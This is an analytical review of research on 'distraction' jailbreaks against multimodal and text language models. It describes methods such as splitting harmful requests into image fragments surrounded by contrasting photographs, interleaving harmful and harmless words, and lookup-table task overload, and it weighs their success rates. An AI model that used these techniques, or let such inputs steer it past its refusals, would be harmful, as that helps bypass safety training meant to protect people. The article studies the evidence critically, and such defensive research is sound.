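# Distraction as a jailbreak mechanism: whether a demanding visual task weakens a model's safety checks

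## How a multimodal model refuses, and what distraction would mean

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. For example, a user can give GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Claude Sonnet 4 a photograph or chart along with a question and get an answer in words. Developers train these models to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give such help anyway.

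Many jailbreaks disguise the harmful request, but since 2024 several research groups have reported jailbreaks that seem to work by giving the model more to do. In the same response, the model must also carry out an auxiliary task, which is extra work unrelated to the harmful request, such as following a chain of numbers through a series of images. The distraction hypothesis is that the demands of other work or content reduce a model's capacity to notice and refuse harm. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) named the idea in *Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking* and applied it to crowded images. Other groups have applied it to puzzles, diagrams and long stretches of reasoning.

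The best defence depends on whether the hypothesis is right. Moving the safety check into a separate step should help if workload is the cause, but more varied safety training would probably work better if the cause is an unusual format. Most of the experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, which their makers have since replaced.

### Images as tokens, and the attention they share

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. An image must also be converted into vectors. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder turns patches of the picture into vectors, a projector converts those into vectors the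 language model can take, and the results join the text tokens in one sequence. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with image and text tokens interleaved. One picture commonly takes up hundreds of tokens, so image tokens can easily outnumber the words of the request.

Tokens affect one another only in the attention heads, of which every layer has several. When a head processes a token, it computes a query vector for that token, and a key vector and a value vector for each token it can draw on. The dot product of the query with a key, scaled by a constant, gives that key's token a score $s_j$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

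$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{s_k}}$$

The head's output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by the $a_j$. An attention weight is therefore one token's share of that average when the model processes another token.

The weights always sum to one, which gives the distraction hypothesis its most concrete basis. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, point out that under softmax an added token always lowers the weights of the tokens already there, so long as their scores stay the same. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, every weight shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of tokens $n$ grows. They also trained a small model with a single attention head to pick out the largest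 item in sets of up to 16. The head put its weight sharply on the right item in sets of that size, but the weight spread towards uniform as they kept doubling the size of the set.

### More input need not mean less attention to safety

Suppose 20 tokens carry the information that makes a request harmful, each with an attention score of 2, and they compete with 100 image tokens that each score 0. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, the 20 tokens contribute about 148 to the softmax total and the image tokens contribute 100. The 20 tokens therefore get 148/248, or about 60%, of the attention. With 1,000 image tokens and the same scores, the 20 tokens' share falls to 148/1,148, or about 13%.

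The example so far looks like distraction because it holds the scores fixed, but the model computes them afresh for each input. If the score of the safety-relevant tokens rises from 2 to 5, their contribution goes up to about 2,968 and their share to about 75%, which is more than they had with the small image. Keeping the original 60% would take a rise of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, because the image grew tenfold. Some proposed fixes for long inputs build in this kind of compensation. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) examines one that multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

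A gap of 5 is realistic. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread between the highest and lowest score in each head of two Gemma models, Google's small open models, on a text of about 4,000 tokens. The average was 5.69 in the 2B model and 5.82 in the 7B model. Their bound implies that a head with that average spread can give no single token more than about 7% of its attention at that length. But heads differ widely, and the largest spread in the 2B model was 14.78, which is enough for a head to put nearly all its attention on one token out of 4,000. The number of image tokens is therefore not enough to determine how much attention the safety-relevant tokens get.

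A measured fall in attention is weaker evidence than it looks, because a token's attention weight doesn't always reflect its influence on the output. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes "attention sinks", the first few tokens of an input, which receive much of the attention when nothing else is strongly relevant, whatever they contain. A system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) usually comes first, so part of the attention it receives may have nothing to do with the safety rules in it. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that spreading attention over irrelevant tokens does not necessarily change a layer's output. If the value vectors of those tokens contribute nothing to the part of the output that matters, the relevant signal shrinks but keeps its direction, and the normalisation step that follows can restore its size.

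*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open multimodal model, image tokens received less attention per token than text tokens at every depth, though the balance shifted somewhat towards the image in deeper layers. An experimenter who finds a lot of attention on an image therefore needs to compare it with the attention on a harmless image of the same size before calling it distraction.

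### Refusal without a separate checker

Before safety training, a language model will continue almost any text in a plausible way, including a harmful request. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good responses, including refusals, and on comparisons in which people prefer one response to another. This training adjusts the same weights that the model uses for everything else, and adds no separate component to check the request before the model responds. The model refuses when the whole input makes the opening words of a refusal the most likely next tokens.

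This is what makes the distraction hypothesis plausible in the first place. Whatever computation separates harmful requests from harmless ones runs through the same layers and heads as the reading of the image and the solving of the task. (Companies can also put separate filters around a model, which inspect what goes in or comes out. A test through a company's public interface then measures the filters and the model together.)

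Researchers can look for traces of refusal in a model's internal activations, the vectors it computes between layers. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StructBreak*, averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and subtracted the average for harmless requests that it answered. The difference is called a refusal direction. They then computed the cosine similarity between this direction and the activation for a new input. A clearly positive value means that the input resembles the refused requests, and a value near zero means that it has little in common with them along this direction. Because the two groups differ in harmfulness as well as in refusal, the direction may partly track the topic. A value near zero would be expected both if the extra work had interfered with recognising harm and if the harm had been well hidden, so it does not identify the cause.

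### What the experiments count

The main outcome in nearly all of this research is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge (a model or person) marks as answered harmfully. The rate can vary a good deal with the choice of judge and rules. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, used a published classifier built to label responses as harmful or safe. Luo and colleagues used GPT-5, and counted a success only if the response did not refuse, broke the safety rules and gave a substantive answer. They also allowed up to three attempts per image and stopped at the first success. A request that succeeds 40% of the time on a single try would succeed 78% of the time within three, if the tries were independent. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and the reliable comparisons are mostly those within one experiment.

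A model can have a low attack success rate without being good at refusing. Chen and colleagues sorted the safe responses and found that many came from models that had misread the task or answered evasively. This complicates any test of distraction, because a harder task can lower the attack success rate simply by causing the model to fail at the whole task.

Some groups also report attention entropy, a measure of how widely attention is spread:

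$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \ln a_j$$

Entropy is zero when one token gets all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when every token gets the same weight. Dividing by $\ln n$ gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. In the calculation above, normalised entropy is about 0.90 with the small image, 0.98 with the large one, and 0.66 once the safety-relevant tokens score 5. The lowest value occurs when the safety-relevant tokens get the most attention. But the entropy would have been exactly the same if the 20 high-scoring tokens had belonged to a puzzle instead, because entropy measures how narrow the attention is, not where it falls.

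That is awkward for the hypothesis, because its supporters have described the damage both ways. Yang and colleagues write that attention disperses across many elements, which would mean high entropy. Chen and colleagues suggest that models concentrate too much on solving the task, which would mean low entropy. Either could happen, but a hypothesis that allows both needs a further measurement that could show it to be wrong.

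The groups also use different formulas. Chen and colleagues compute the entropy of each head and then average, whereas Luo and colleagues average the heads' weights and then compute the entropy. If two heads each put all their weight on a different token, the first method gives 0 and the second gives $\ln 2$, about 0.69, before normalising.

### Limited capacity, an idea from psychology

A sum of weights isn't enough to support the hypothesis, which also assumes that noticing harm and doing other work draw on the same limited resource. The groups that propose the hypothesis mostly borrow this idea from research on people. Chen and colleagues cite the psychologist Donald Norman and the computer scientist Daniel Bobrow, who published their account in 1975. In a passage that Smith (2003) quotes in *Course Handout*, Norman and Bobrow include processing effort, forms of memory capacity and communication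 channels among the mind's resources.

They also distinguished two kinds of limit on performance. As Knight, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Data‐Limit Account of Release From Masking During Speech‐on‐Speech Listening*, performance on a task is resource-limited if it depends mainly on how much processing the person devotes to it, and data-limited if it depends mainly on the quality of the information available, so that more effort would hardly help. Knight and colleagues had 240 people transcribe one of two voices speaking at once, and tested their working memory and attention. Scores on those tests predicted performance least well when the competing voice masked the target most heavily, because extra capacity helped little when people could hear too little of the target.

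Under the distraction hypothesis, a jailbroken model's failure to refuse is resource-limited, meaning that the input contains the evidence of harm and the model would have refused if it had less else to do. Splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking fragments might instead cause a data-limited failure. Most human tasks fall between these two extremes, and there is no obvious reason why jailbreaks would differ.

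The other source is cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller set out in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988). Sweller argued that conventional problem solving leaves too little processing capacity for acquiring schemas, the organised knowledge that distinguishes experts from novices. Later versions of the theory, which *Cognitive load, affect, and regulatory strategies* summarises, separate the load inherent in the material from the extraneous load that poor instruction adds. Learning suffers when their total exceeds working memory capacity. Luo and colleagues draw on Sweller's theory to propose that safety guardrails and structural reasoning compete for a finite amount of attention.

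The analogy is loose. Sweller's theory is about learning, and a model does not ordinarily change its weights when it answers a request, so it is not acquiring schemas that load could disrupt. Dropping a safety rule is a different failure from learning less. Human working memory also has a limited duration as well as a limited capacity, while a model's attention heads can use its input tokens however long the response takes. The model runs every token through all its layers, so a longer input gets more computation in total instead of sharing a fixed amount. The sum of the attention weights in each head stays fixed, as do the number of layers and the size of the vectors.

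The biggest gap is probably between the amount of visual input and its difficulty. A hard puzzle can take up the same number of image tokens as an easy one. Softmax arithmetic explains why a larger image might dilute attention, but it doesn't by itself explain why a harder puzzle of the same size would. The harder puzzle would have to change the attention scores, or take up attention heads or space in the vectors that the model also needs to recognise harm. This could well happen, but it needs evidence.

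Psychologists have had trouble with the same step. Hommel (2020), in *Dual-Task Performance*, complains that nobody has established what the limited mental resource is, and that using limited capacity to explain people's limited ability to do two things at once is very close to circular reasoning. *Atypical resource allocation may contribute to many aspects of autism* adds that an apparent shortage of capacity can have other causes, such as cross-talk, where the outputs of one task interfere with the other. An auxiliary task might likewise change a model's response without exhausting any resource.

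### Three rival explanations

A jailbreak that adds work usually changes other things about the input too. Yang and colleagues, for instance, designed their images to be demanding and also to fall outside the range of inputs that safety training covers. Identifying which change makes the attack succeed requires a control condition, an input that differs from the tested one only in the factor under study. The cleanest test makes the auxiliary task harder while keeping the length and format the same and the harmful request plainly visible. The distraction hypothesis predicts that the attack success rate will then rise, at least while the model can still manage both tasks.

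Concealment makes harmful intent hard to recognise however demanding the task is, for example by splitting or disguising the request. If concealment alone explains the jailbreaks, making the task harder should not change the attack success rate when the request is in plain view.

Unfamiliar input is unlike the examples developers used in safety training, so learned refusal may not carry over to it. If unfamiliarity explains the jailbreak, a harder task should raise the success rate only if it also makes the input less familiar, and an easy but unfamiliar task should work just as well.

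A response has a compliant opening if it begins by carrying out a harmless part of the task, which may make the model less likely to refuse later. If this explains the jailbreak, the difficulty of the visual task should matter only because it affects what the model writes first. A harder task should therefore have no effect if the model must address the harmful request before anything else.

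## Text-only experiments with extra tasks and irrelevant text

In *Cognitive Overload*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied Sweller's cognitive load theory to jailbreaks of text-only language models and proposed that an overly complex prompt could lead to harmful answers. They tested eleven models of the time, including versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5).

Their three methods were translating the harmful request into other languages, replacing its most sensitive words with milder ones, and recasting it as a question about what could have led to a given outcome. None gave the model an auxiliary task. Recasting the requests raised the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, from 0% to 88.3% for ChatGPT. For Llama 2, the rate rose from 0.2% to 43.5% in the 13B model, but only from 0% to 5% in the 7B model. Any response that contained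 none of the listed refusal phrases counted as a success, so some of these successes may have been muddled or harmless answers.

Xu and colleagues' own comparisons suggest that wording mattered more than load. Replacing a request's sensitive words raised the success rate, whereas paraphrasing it generally did not, and neither change gives the model much more to do. The researchers also tried two-turn conversations that switched language. The models mostly refused when a harmless exchange in another language preceded a harmful question in English. They were much more vulnerable when the exchange was in English and the harmful question was in the other language, especially if that language's word order was far from that of English. The models had to handle two languages either way, so unfamiliar input seems a better explanation than overload. However, a harmful question in another language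 succeeded more often after an English exchange than it did alone, which favours load.

### Extra tasks around a disguised request

Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi (2024), in *Cognitive Overload Attack*, added actual extra tasks, such as writing out long runs of numbers in words, and combined them into six levels of increasing load. They first checked that the tasks were a burden by testing the models on 100 harmless questions, and the answers got significantly worse as the load rose.

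Upadhayay and colleagues then replaced the harmless questions with harmful requests. On a set of 232, Claude 3 Opus gave harmful answers to all of them at some load level, Llama 3 70B to 93%, GPT-4 to 91% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 84%. The paper's plots show these rates rising with load, but the procedure guarantees a rise because it started at the lowest level, moved up only when an attack failed, and added each level's successes to the running total.

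The counts for each level show that higher levels helped the attack on some models. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 31 harmful answers at the first level, 40 at the second and 70 at the third, even though fewer attempts reached the later levels. On a second set of 100 requests, GPT-4 gave none at the two lowest levels and 42 at the third. Claude 3 Opus, however, gave 213 of its 232 harmful answers at the lowest level, so extra load can explain few of them.

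It's hard to attribute this to the load, because Upadhayay and colleagues also paraphrased every request and obscured its text. Several of the extra tasks made the model work on the obscured text, so a higher load level could also mean more handling of the disguise. The results for harmful requests start at the lowest load level and include no success rate for the disguise alone. Llama Guard 2, a separate filter model, recognised none of the inputs as harmful, even though it had no extra tasks to carry out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was good at spotting the hidden requests and resisted the attack at all six load levels. The attack reached a 53% success rate against it only after the attackers changed both the tasks and the disguise.

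Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adjacent Words, Divergent Intents*, came closer to separating the two. They mixed the words of a harmful request with those of a harmless question and tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. With up to 100 queries per request, the attack success rate averaged 95%. When asked directly, GPT-4o answered 2% of the same requests and DeepSeek-V3 10%, but Mistral 7B answered 83%.

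In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, one version of the instructions told the model to answer both questions at once, and another told it to skip the harmless question and leave blanks where that answer would have gone. Both versions mixed the questions in the same way, so the distraction hypothesis predicts more harmful answers when the model has to answer both. Instead, the attack's average success rate was lower when the model answered both questions (79%) than when it skipped the harmless one (91%). For Llama 2 13B, the rates were 44% and 81%, and no model had a higher rate when answering both.

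This doesn't rule out an effect of load. The model still has to separate the two questions to skip one, and writing blanks also takes some work. Answering both questions may also make the harmful answer worse, so that the judge marks it as a failure. That loss of quality seems small for GPT-4o, at least on school mathematics problems, where its accuracy on the main question was 87% when it answered both and 90% when it skipped one. Either way, the attack clearly didn't depend on the model answering the second question.

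Jiang and colleagues also ran their inputs through OpenAI's moderation filter. It flagged 71% of the harmful requests on their own, but only 32% to 50% when their words were mixed with those of a harmless question. When a harmful request was mixed with a copy of itself, so that no harmless content was present, the rate was still only 48% to 56%. The filter's only task was to classify the text, so the format alone must have made the harm harder to recognise.

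Yang (2026), in *Multi-Stream Perturbation Attack*, extended this approach to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The mixed tasks clearly strained the models. Qwen3 8B's reasoning ran past 10,000 characters, compared with 2,000 to 4,000 under most other attacks. In up to 17% of cases, Qwen3 4B's reasoning collapsed into repetition or hit the length limit without an answer. But the harmful request was still in fragments throughout, so these experiments, too, can't separate the effect of load from the effect of disguise.

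### How many tasks, and how many tries

If load is the cause, five added tasks should weaken a model's safety checks more than one does. In *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, Tian and Tandon (2026) used a language model to blend each of 100 harmful requests with one to five harmless tasks, then sent the results to small open models. Qwen3-4B answered 3% of the requests when asked directly, 86% with one added task, and 96% once the search had gone up to five tasks.

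Almost all of the measured increase came with the first added task, which raised the success rate from 3% to 86%, but much of that rise may be due to extra tries. The direct request was tried only once, while each number of added tasks got 20 tries, and one harmful answer among the 20 counted as a success for that request. If the tries were independent and every request equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 9% per try would be enough to reach 86% in 20 tries, so the true effect of adding a task may be closer to a rise from 3% to 9%.

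Tian and Tandon also had a second judge score how fully each response carried out the harmful request, from 0 to 1. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.105 on direct requests, 0.092 with one added task and 0.076 with five. The typical response did not become more harmful as the tasks piled up. (Part of this decline may come from a cap on response length, since the extra tasks left less room for the harmful one.)

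Wording made a large difference even when the tasks were the same. Tian and Tandon had two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B, write prompts from the same combinations of tasks. Against Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version with different safety behaviour, the 32B model's prompts succeeded on 73% of requests and the 14B model's on 57%.

### A lookup task before a plain request

The best text-only evidence for distraction comes from an experiment that left the harmful request in plain words. In *Harnessing Task Overload for Scalable Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2024) made the model decode meaningless strings with a lookup table before responding to the request. On the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, the attack success rate for Llama 3 8B rose from 1% to 64% when another language model judged the responses, and from 6% to 77% when they were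 checked against a list of refusal phrases. With the language model as judge, the rate for Vicuna 7B rose from 8% to 78%. The rate for Llama 2 7B barely changed, at 6% on JailbreakBench and 0% on AdvBench. The workflow repeats the attack until it succeeds, so these may not be success rates for a single attempt.

Dong and colleagues varied the load in three ways without changing the request:

- **More strings to decode** raised the success rate clearly, and also made the model's decoding much less accurate.
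- **A bigger lookup table** made the success rate fluctuate without a steady rise, and had little effect on decoding accuracy.
- **Longer strings** let the attack succeed with a smaller table, at least in one of two models, but decoding became more accurate.

The distraction hypothesis predicts the first two results. A bigger table adds tokens without making the task much harder, and it did not reliably weaken refusal. Adding more strings made the task harder, and refusal fell. Larger models also needed more strings. The attack's success rate reached 100% with two strings on Qwen2.5-3B, but peaked with four on Qwen2.5-32B. The third result fits less well, since longer strings seem to have helped the attack while making the lookup easier.

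The first result has a confound, though. The model writes out its decoded strings before it reaches the harmful request, so more strings also mean a longer compliant opening. A useful control would have the model copy out the same number of already decoded strings, which would keep the opening as long but make the task trivial.

Dong and colleagues also tested harmless instructions after the lookup task. The model followed them about as well as before, and slightly better when the lookup task had more strings or a bigger table. They conclude that safety mechanisms may be more sensitive to a shortage of resources than ordinary tasks are. That is possible, but a model short of capacity should get worse at most tasks. The result fits at least as well with the idea that the lookup task changes how the model responds to a harmful request without using up its capacity.

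### Irrelevant text that left refusal intact

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) placed irrelevant text before the question instead of giving the model an extra task. The distractors were random documents or random chat histories, most of them over 12,000 tokens long.

For their safety test, Lee and colleagues took harmful requests from two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, and rewrote them with two established jailbreak methods, so the prompts were adversarial before they added any distractor. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

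| Model | Benchmark | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | StrongREJECT | 79.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 |
| | HarmBench | 85.9 | 78.0 | 77.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | StrongREJECT | 39.0 | 35.4 | 42.0 |
| | HarmBench | 38.4 | 40.0 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | StrongREJECT | 36.0 | 50.0 | 43.9 |
| | HarmBench | 40.4 | 48.0 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | StrongREJECT | 47.0 | 45.4 | 58.0 |
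| | HarmBench | 38.0 | 39.0 | 57.0 |

The refusal rate rose in 11 of the 16 comparisons and fell in five. The biggest rise was 19 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with random chat, and the biggest fall was about 9 points, for gpt-oss-120b. Each percentage seems to come from about 100 prompts. If so, a 5-point difference could easily be chance. These distractors do not seem to have generally weakened refusal, and they probably strengthened it in the Gemini models.

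Lee and colleagues used XSTest, a set of harmless questions that tend to provoke needless refusals, to check whether the higher refusal rate arose because distractors make a model refuse everything more often. Refusals on these questions fell or stayed about the same. They guess that irrelevant text makes a jailbreak easier to detect by amplifying its subtle signs, but they did not test this. The distractors may also have interfered with the attack. An adversarial prompt depends on how the model interprets its wording, and 12,000 tokens of unrelated text could weaken that effect as easily as they could weaken a safety check.

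In the same paper, Lee and colleagues state that random distractors are enough to bypass guardrails. Their examples offer only limited support for the distraction hypothesis because they come from a test of social bias, which measures biased answers, not refusal of harmful requests. The drop they cite, from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, occurred with distractors written to resemble the question rather than random ones. The score was 90.0 with random documents and 84.0 with random chat.

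### Required work, and requests in plain view

Dong and colleagues made the model do something with the extra material, whereas Lee and colleagues let it ignore the material. This could explain why their results differ. A model can give irrelevant text low attention scores, but it can't do that to a table it needs. (Irrelevant photographs lowered attack success in one of the image experiments, too.)

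The distractors did impair other work, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score on eleven benchmarks without harmful requests fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents and to 62.5 with random chat, yet it refused more of the adversarial prompts. Dong and colleagues found the reverse, with performance on ordinary tasks holding up while refusals fell sharply. If noticing harm and doing other work drew on one shared capacity, the two should have declined together.

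The requests also differed. Llama 3 8B refused nearly all of the plain requests before the lookup task was added, so its refusal rate could hardly rise. Three of Lee and colleagues' four models initially refused fewer than half of the adversarial prompts, so their rates could move either way. The fourth, gpt-oss-120b, started with the highest refusal rates and was the only model whose rates mostly fell. If extra text made refusal less predictable, lowering high rates and raising low ones, it would produce both sets of results without any limit on capacity. Neither group tested a plain request after long irrelevant text or an adversarial prompt after a demanding task, which would separate these explanations.

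## Unrelated pictures around a harmful request

Yang and colleagues, who named the distraction hypothesis, tested it with pictures the model could ignore. They proposed that complex images increase "token complexity/diversity, which raises the processing burden" on a model, and this "overload can weaken the model's defenses".

The method splits a harmful request into parts and shows each part as an image of text. Unrelated photographs fill the rest of one large composite image. The text prompt contains a harmless-looking instruction to deal with the parts together and a note that the other pictures might be useful but aren't essential. The model doesn't have to do anything with the photographs, so the experiment tests the effect of visual clutter more than the effect of a demanding task.

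Yang and colleagues ran the method six times on 750 harmful requests. The average attack success rate was 42% for GPT-4o, 45% for GPT-4V, 58% for GPT-4o mini and 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The method has had lower success rates on some newer models. They then varied the input to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with one run per variation.

| Input to GPT-4o | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole request as an image | 3.2 |
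| Three parts | 18.8 |
| Six parts | 29.9 |
| Nine parts | 27.5 |
| Three parts and nine noise images | 20.0 |
| Three parts and nine copies of one similar picture | 24.7 |
| Three parts and nine similar pictures | 32.5 |
| Three parts and nine contrasting pictures | 43.7 |

The contrasting pictures were the ones in a pool of 10,000 that were least like the request and each other. Three of them raised the success rate from 18.8% to 31.6%, and nine raised it to 43.7%. Using twelve made little further difference.

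Some of the smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance. The fall between six and nine parts is only 18 requests out of 750, and the rise from adding noise images is only nine. But the gap between noise and contrasting photographs is far too big to be chance, and it counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. Nine noise images fill as much of the composite as nine photographs, so they should take up about as many tokens, yet they barely helped the attack. Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o recognises noise as carrying little information. If so, the content of the pictures matters, and the number of tokens alone doesn't matter much.

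### Distraction distance

To measure how distracting a set of pictures is, Yang and colleagues used CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors so that related ones lie close together. Their "distraction distance" adds up the distances between the vectors for the pictures and the request:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \neq i} \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert_2$$

Suppose there are three vectors, at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 4). The distances between them are 6, 5 and 5, which add up to 16. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so $D$ is 32.

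A fourth vector at (3, 0), in the middle of the others, lies at distances of 3, 3 and 4 from them. Adding it raises $D$ to 52, even though the average distance between two vectors falls from 5.3 to 4.3. $D$ therefore rises with every added picture that differs at all from the rest, so it would be expected to rise along with the success rate as Yang and colleagues added photographs.

The comparisons with nine pictures are more informative because the number of pictures stays fixed. The distance was 399 for nine copies of one picture, 1,379 for nine similar pictures and 1,879 for nine contrasting ones, and the success rate rose in the same order. Yang and colleagues don't give the distance for the noise images, though that would have been a good test.

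Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure tracks success only when one factor varies at a time, such as the number of pictures or the way of choosing them. Their figures suggest how it fails when both vary. The average distance in the contrasting set was about 21, so three contrasting pictures and the request would have a total distance of roughly 250. Nine copies of one picture had a total of 399 but a lower success rate (24.7% against 31.6%). They think the cause may be that CLIP represents images differently from the model under attack. It could also be that distance isn't what makes the attack work.

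### What else changed with the pictures

Splitting the request multiplied the success rate by almost six, even with no photographs in the image. This would be expected if splitting conceals the harmful request, since each part looks more innocent than the whole. Yang and colleagues call splitting "structured distraction" because the model has to divide its attention among several questions. But they also write that it obscures the original intent, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

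The photographs could also have helped conceal the harmful request. Unlike a contrasting picture, one similar to the request may well hint at its topic. Yang and colleagues argue, when explaining their design, that such similarity could help a model detect harm. The 11-point advantage of contrasting over similar pictures may therefore come from removing clues. A cleaner comparison would have kept every picture equally unrelated to the request and varied only how much the pictures differed from each other.

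The wording of the instruction mattered about as much as the choice of pictures. With the nine contrasting photographs, a bare instruction to deal with the parts gave 32.0%. Adding a role-play setting raised this to 39.7%, and then adding a remark that the other pictures might be useful raised it to 43.7%. The role-play setting gives the model no extra work, while the remark might do so if it leads the model to examine the photographs more closely. However, the remark's 4-point effect is small enough to be due to chance.

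The biggest gap in the evidence is that Yang and colleagues never put photographs around a whole request. The distraction hypothesis predicts that doing so would make the model more likely to answer, because the photographs would burden it just as much and the harm would be just as visible. If the photographs only make the parts of a split request harder to connect, they should have no effect on a whole one.

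### Retests with more controls

*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the missing test, but with one picture instead of nine. It compares the effect of different images on harmful requests written out in full, in six framings such as a story or an academic analysis. The success rate was 34.8% with no image, 35.5% with either a nature picture or noise, and 37.0% with a blank image. These rates are far enough from 0% and 100% for an effect to show, so one irrelevant picture seems to do very little. Pictures relevant to the task raised the rate to between 43.2% and 47.7%, and the most effective kind showed an authorisation document. This is probably no harder to process than a landscape, but it makes the request look legitimate.

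Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) retested Yang and colleagues' method in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, using 313 different harmful requests and another judge. GPT-4o answered 1.3% of the requests given as plain text, none of those given with one unrelated picture, and 28.4% under the full method. The researchers then changed only what filled the other nine places, keeping the layout and the three parts fixed.

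| Model | Noise (%) | Unrelated photographs (%) | Relevant generated scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 | 31 | 29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19 | 24 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73 | 41 | 66 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 85 | 86 | 84 |

(They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its provider's interface returned no usable response to any of the noise inputs, so those results can't show how the model itself behaves.)

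On GPT-4o, the success rate was 7 points higher with photographs than with noise, compared with 24 points higher in the original experiment, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On Gemma the order reversed, and photographs lowered the success rate by 32 points. Heavily blurring the same photographs raised it from 41% to 55%, and scrambling them raised it to 61%. If informative pictures overloaded the safety check, making them less informative should have lowered the rate. Clear photographs may instead distract a small model from the harmful task itself, so that it gives a worse answer.

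Chen, Dawoud and colleagues also filled the nine places with crops of one picture, three different pictures, or nine. The success rate was 46.0%, 46.0% and 45.4% on Gemma, and 18.5%, 20.8% and 22.0% on Qwen, where the rise could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have missed an effect of a few points, but probably not one close to the 19 points that separated nine copies from nine contrasting pictures in Yang and colleagues' results. The two studies are easier to reconcile if the topic of the pictures caused much of that 19-point gap. Topic can't fully explain it, though. When Chen, Dawoud and colleagues swapped relevant scenes for scenes generated for other harmful requests, the success rate on Qwen fell by 12 points, so relevant pictures helped the attack on that model. They found no clear effect on the other models.

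Small layout details can also have a larger effect than the factor under study. On Gemma, two ways of fitting unrelated photographs into the composite gave success rates of 60% and 41%. The version with the 60% rate had much more white space, although the two also differed in how they resized the photographs. Adding pictures to an image changes its layout as well as its content, so some of the effect that Yang and colleagues attribute to distraction may come from the layout.

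The retest also measured attention directly. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the images that held the parts of the request received a disproportionately large share of the attention, and that share did not vary with the attack success rate. If the surrounding pictures worked by drawing attention away from the request, the attack should have succeeded more often when the share was lower.

### Distractor questions instead of photographs

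Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, replaced the photographs with images of harmless general-knowledge questions, using the same 750 requests and the same judge as Yang and colleagues. Their version succeeded more often than the photographs on all six models tested, by 14 points on Qwen3-VL-8B and 8 on GPT-4.1 mini, but only about 1 on Qwen3-VL-30B. They conclude that distracting meanings work better than distracting pictures. But the two versions also differed in colours and in the position of the parts, and position alone changed the success rate by up to 13 points on the smallest model.

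Their controls, all on Qwen3-VL models, are more useful for judging the hypothesis.

| Input | 4B (%) | 8B (%) | 30B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three parts, no distractors | 30.5 | 27.2 | 56.5 |
| Three parts, nine random questions | 37.2 | 48.1 | 58.4 |
| Three parts, nine least related questions | 48.1 | 52.7 | 57.6 |
| Whole request, nine least related questions | 12.1 | 9.1 | 22.1 |
| Three parts, nine least related questions, all as plain text | 20.1 | 11.6 | 20.3 |

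The distractors clearly helped the attack on the two smaller models, but on the largest they raised the success rate by about one percentage point. Without distractors, the attack still succeeded on 27% to 57% of requests, although Chen, Xu and colleagues describe that version as ineffective. With more than nine questions, the success rate on the smaller models fell by 3 to 8 points.

Questions chosen to be as unrelated as possible to the request and to each other beat random ones by 11 points on the 4B model and 5 on the 8B model, but made no real difference on the 30B model. Workload is unlikely to explain this, since both sets contained nine short questions and the model didn't have to answer any of them. Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest that a random question might happen to relate to the harmful topic and make the model more likely to detect it, so unrelated questions would be a better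 disguise. But all 100 questions in their pool were about ordinary science and culture, so nine random ones would seldom reveal much about the harmful topic. They also propose that handling very different topics is itself a load, but none of their experiments separates that effect from disguise.

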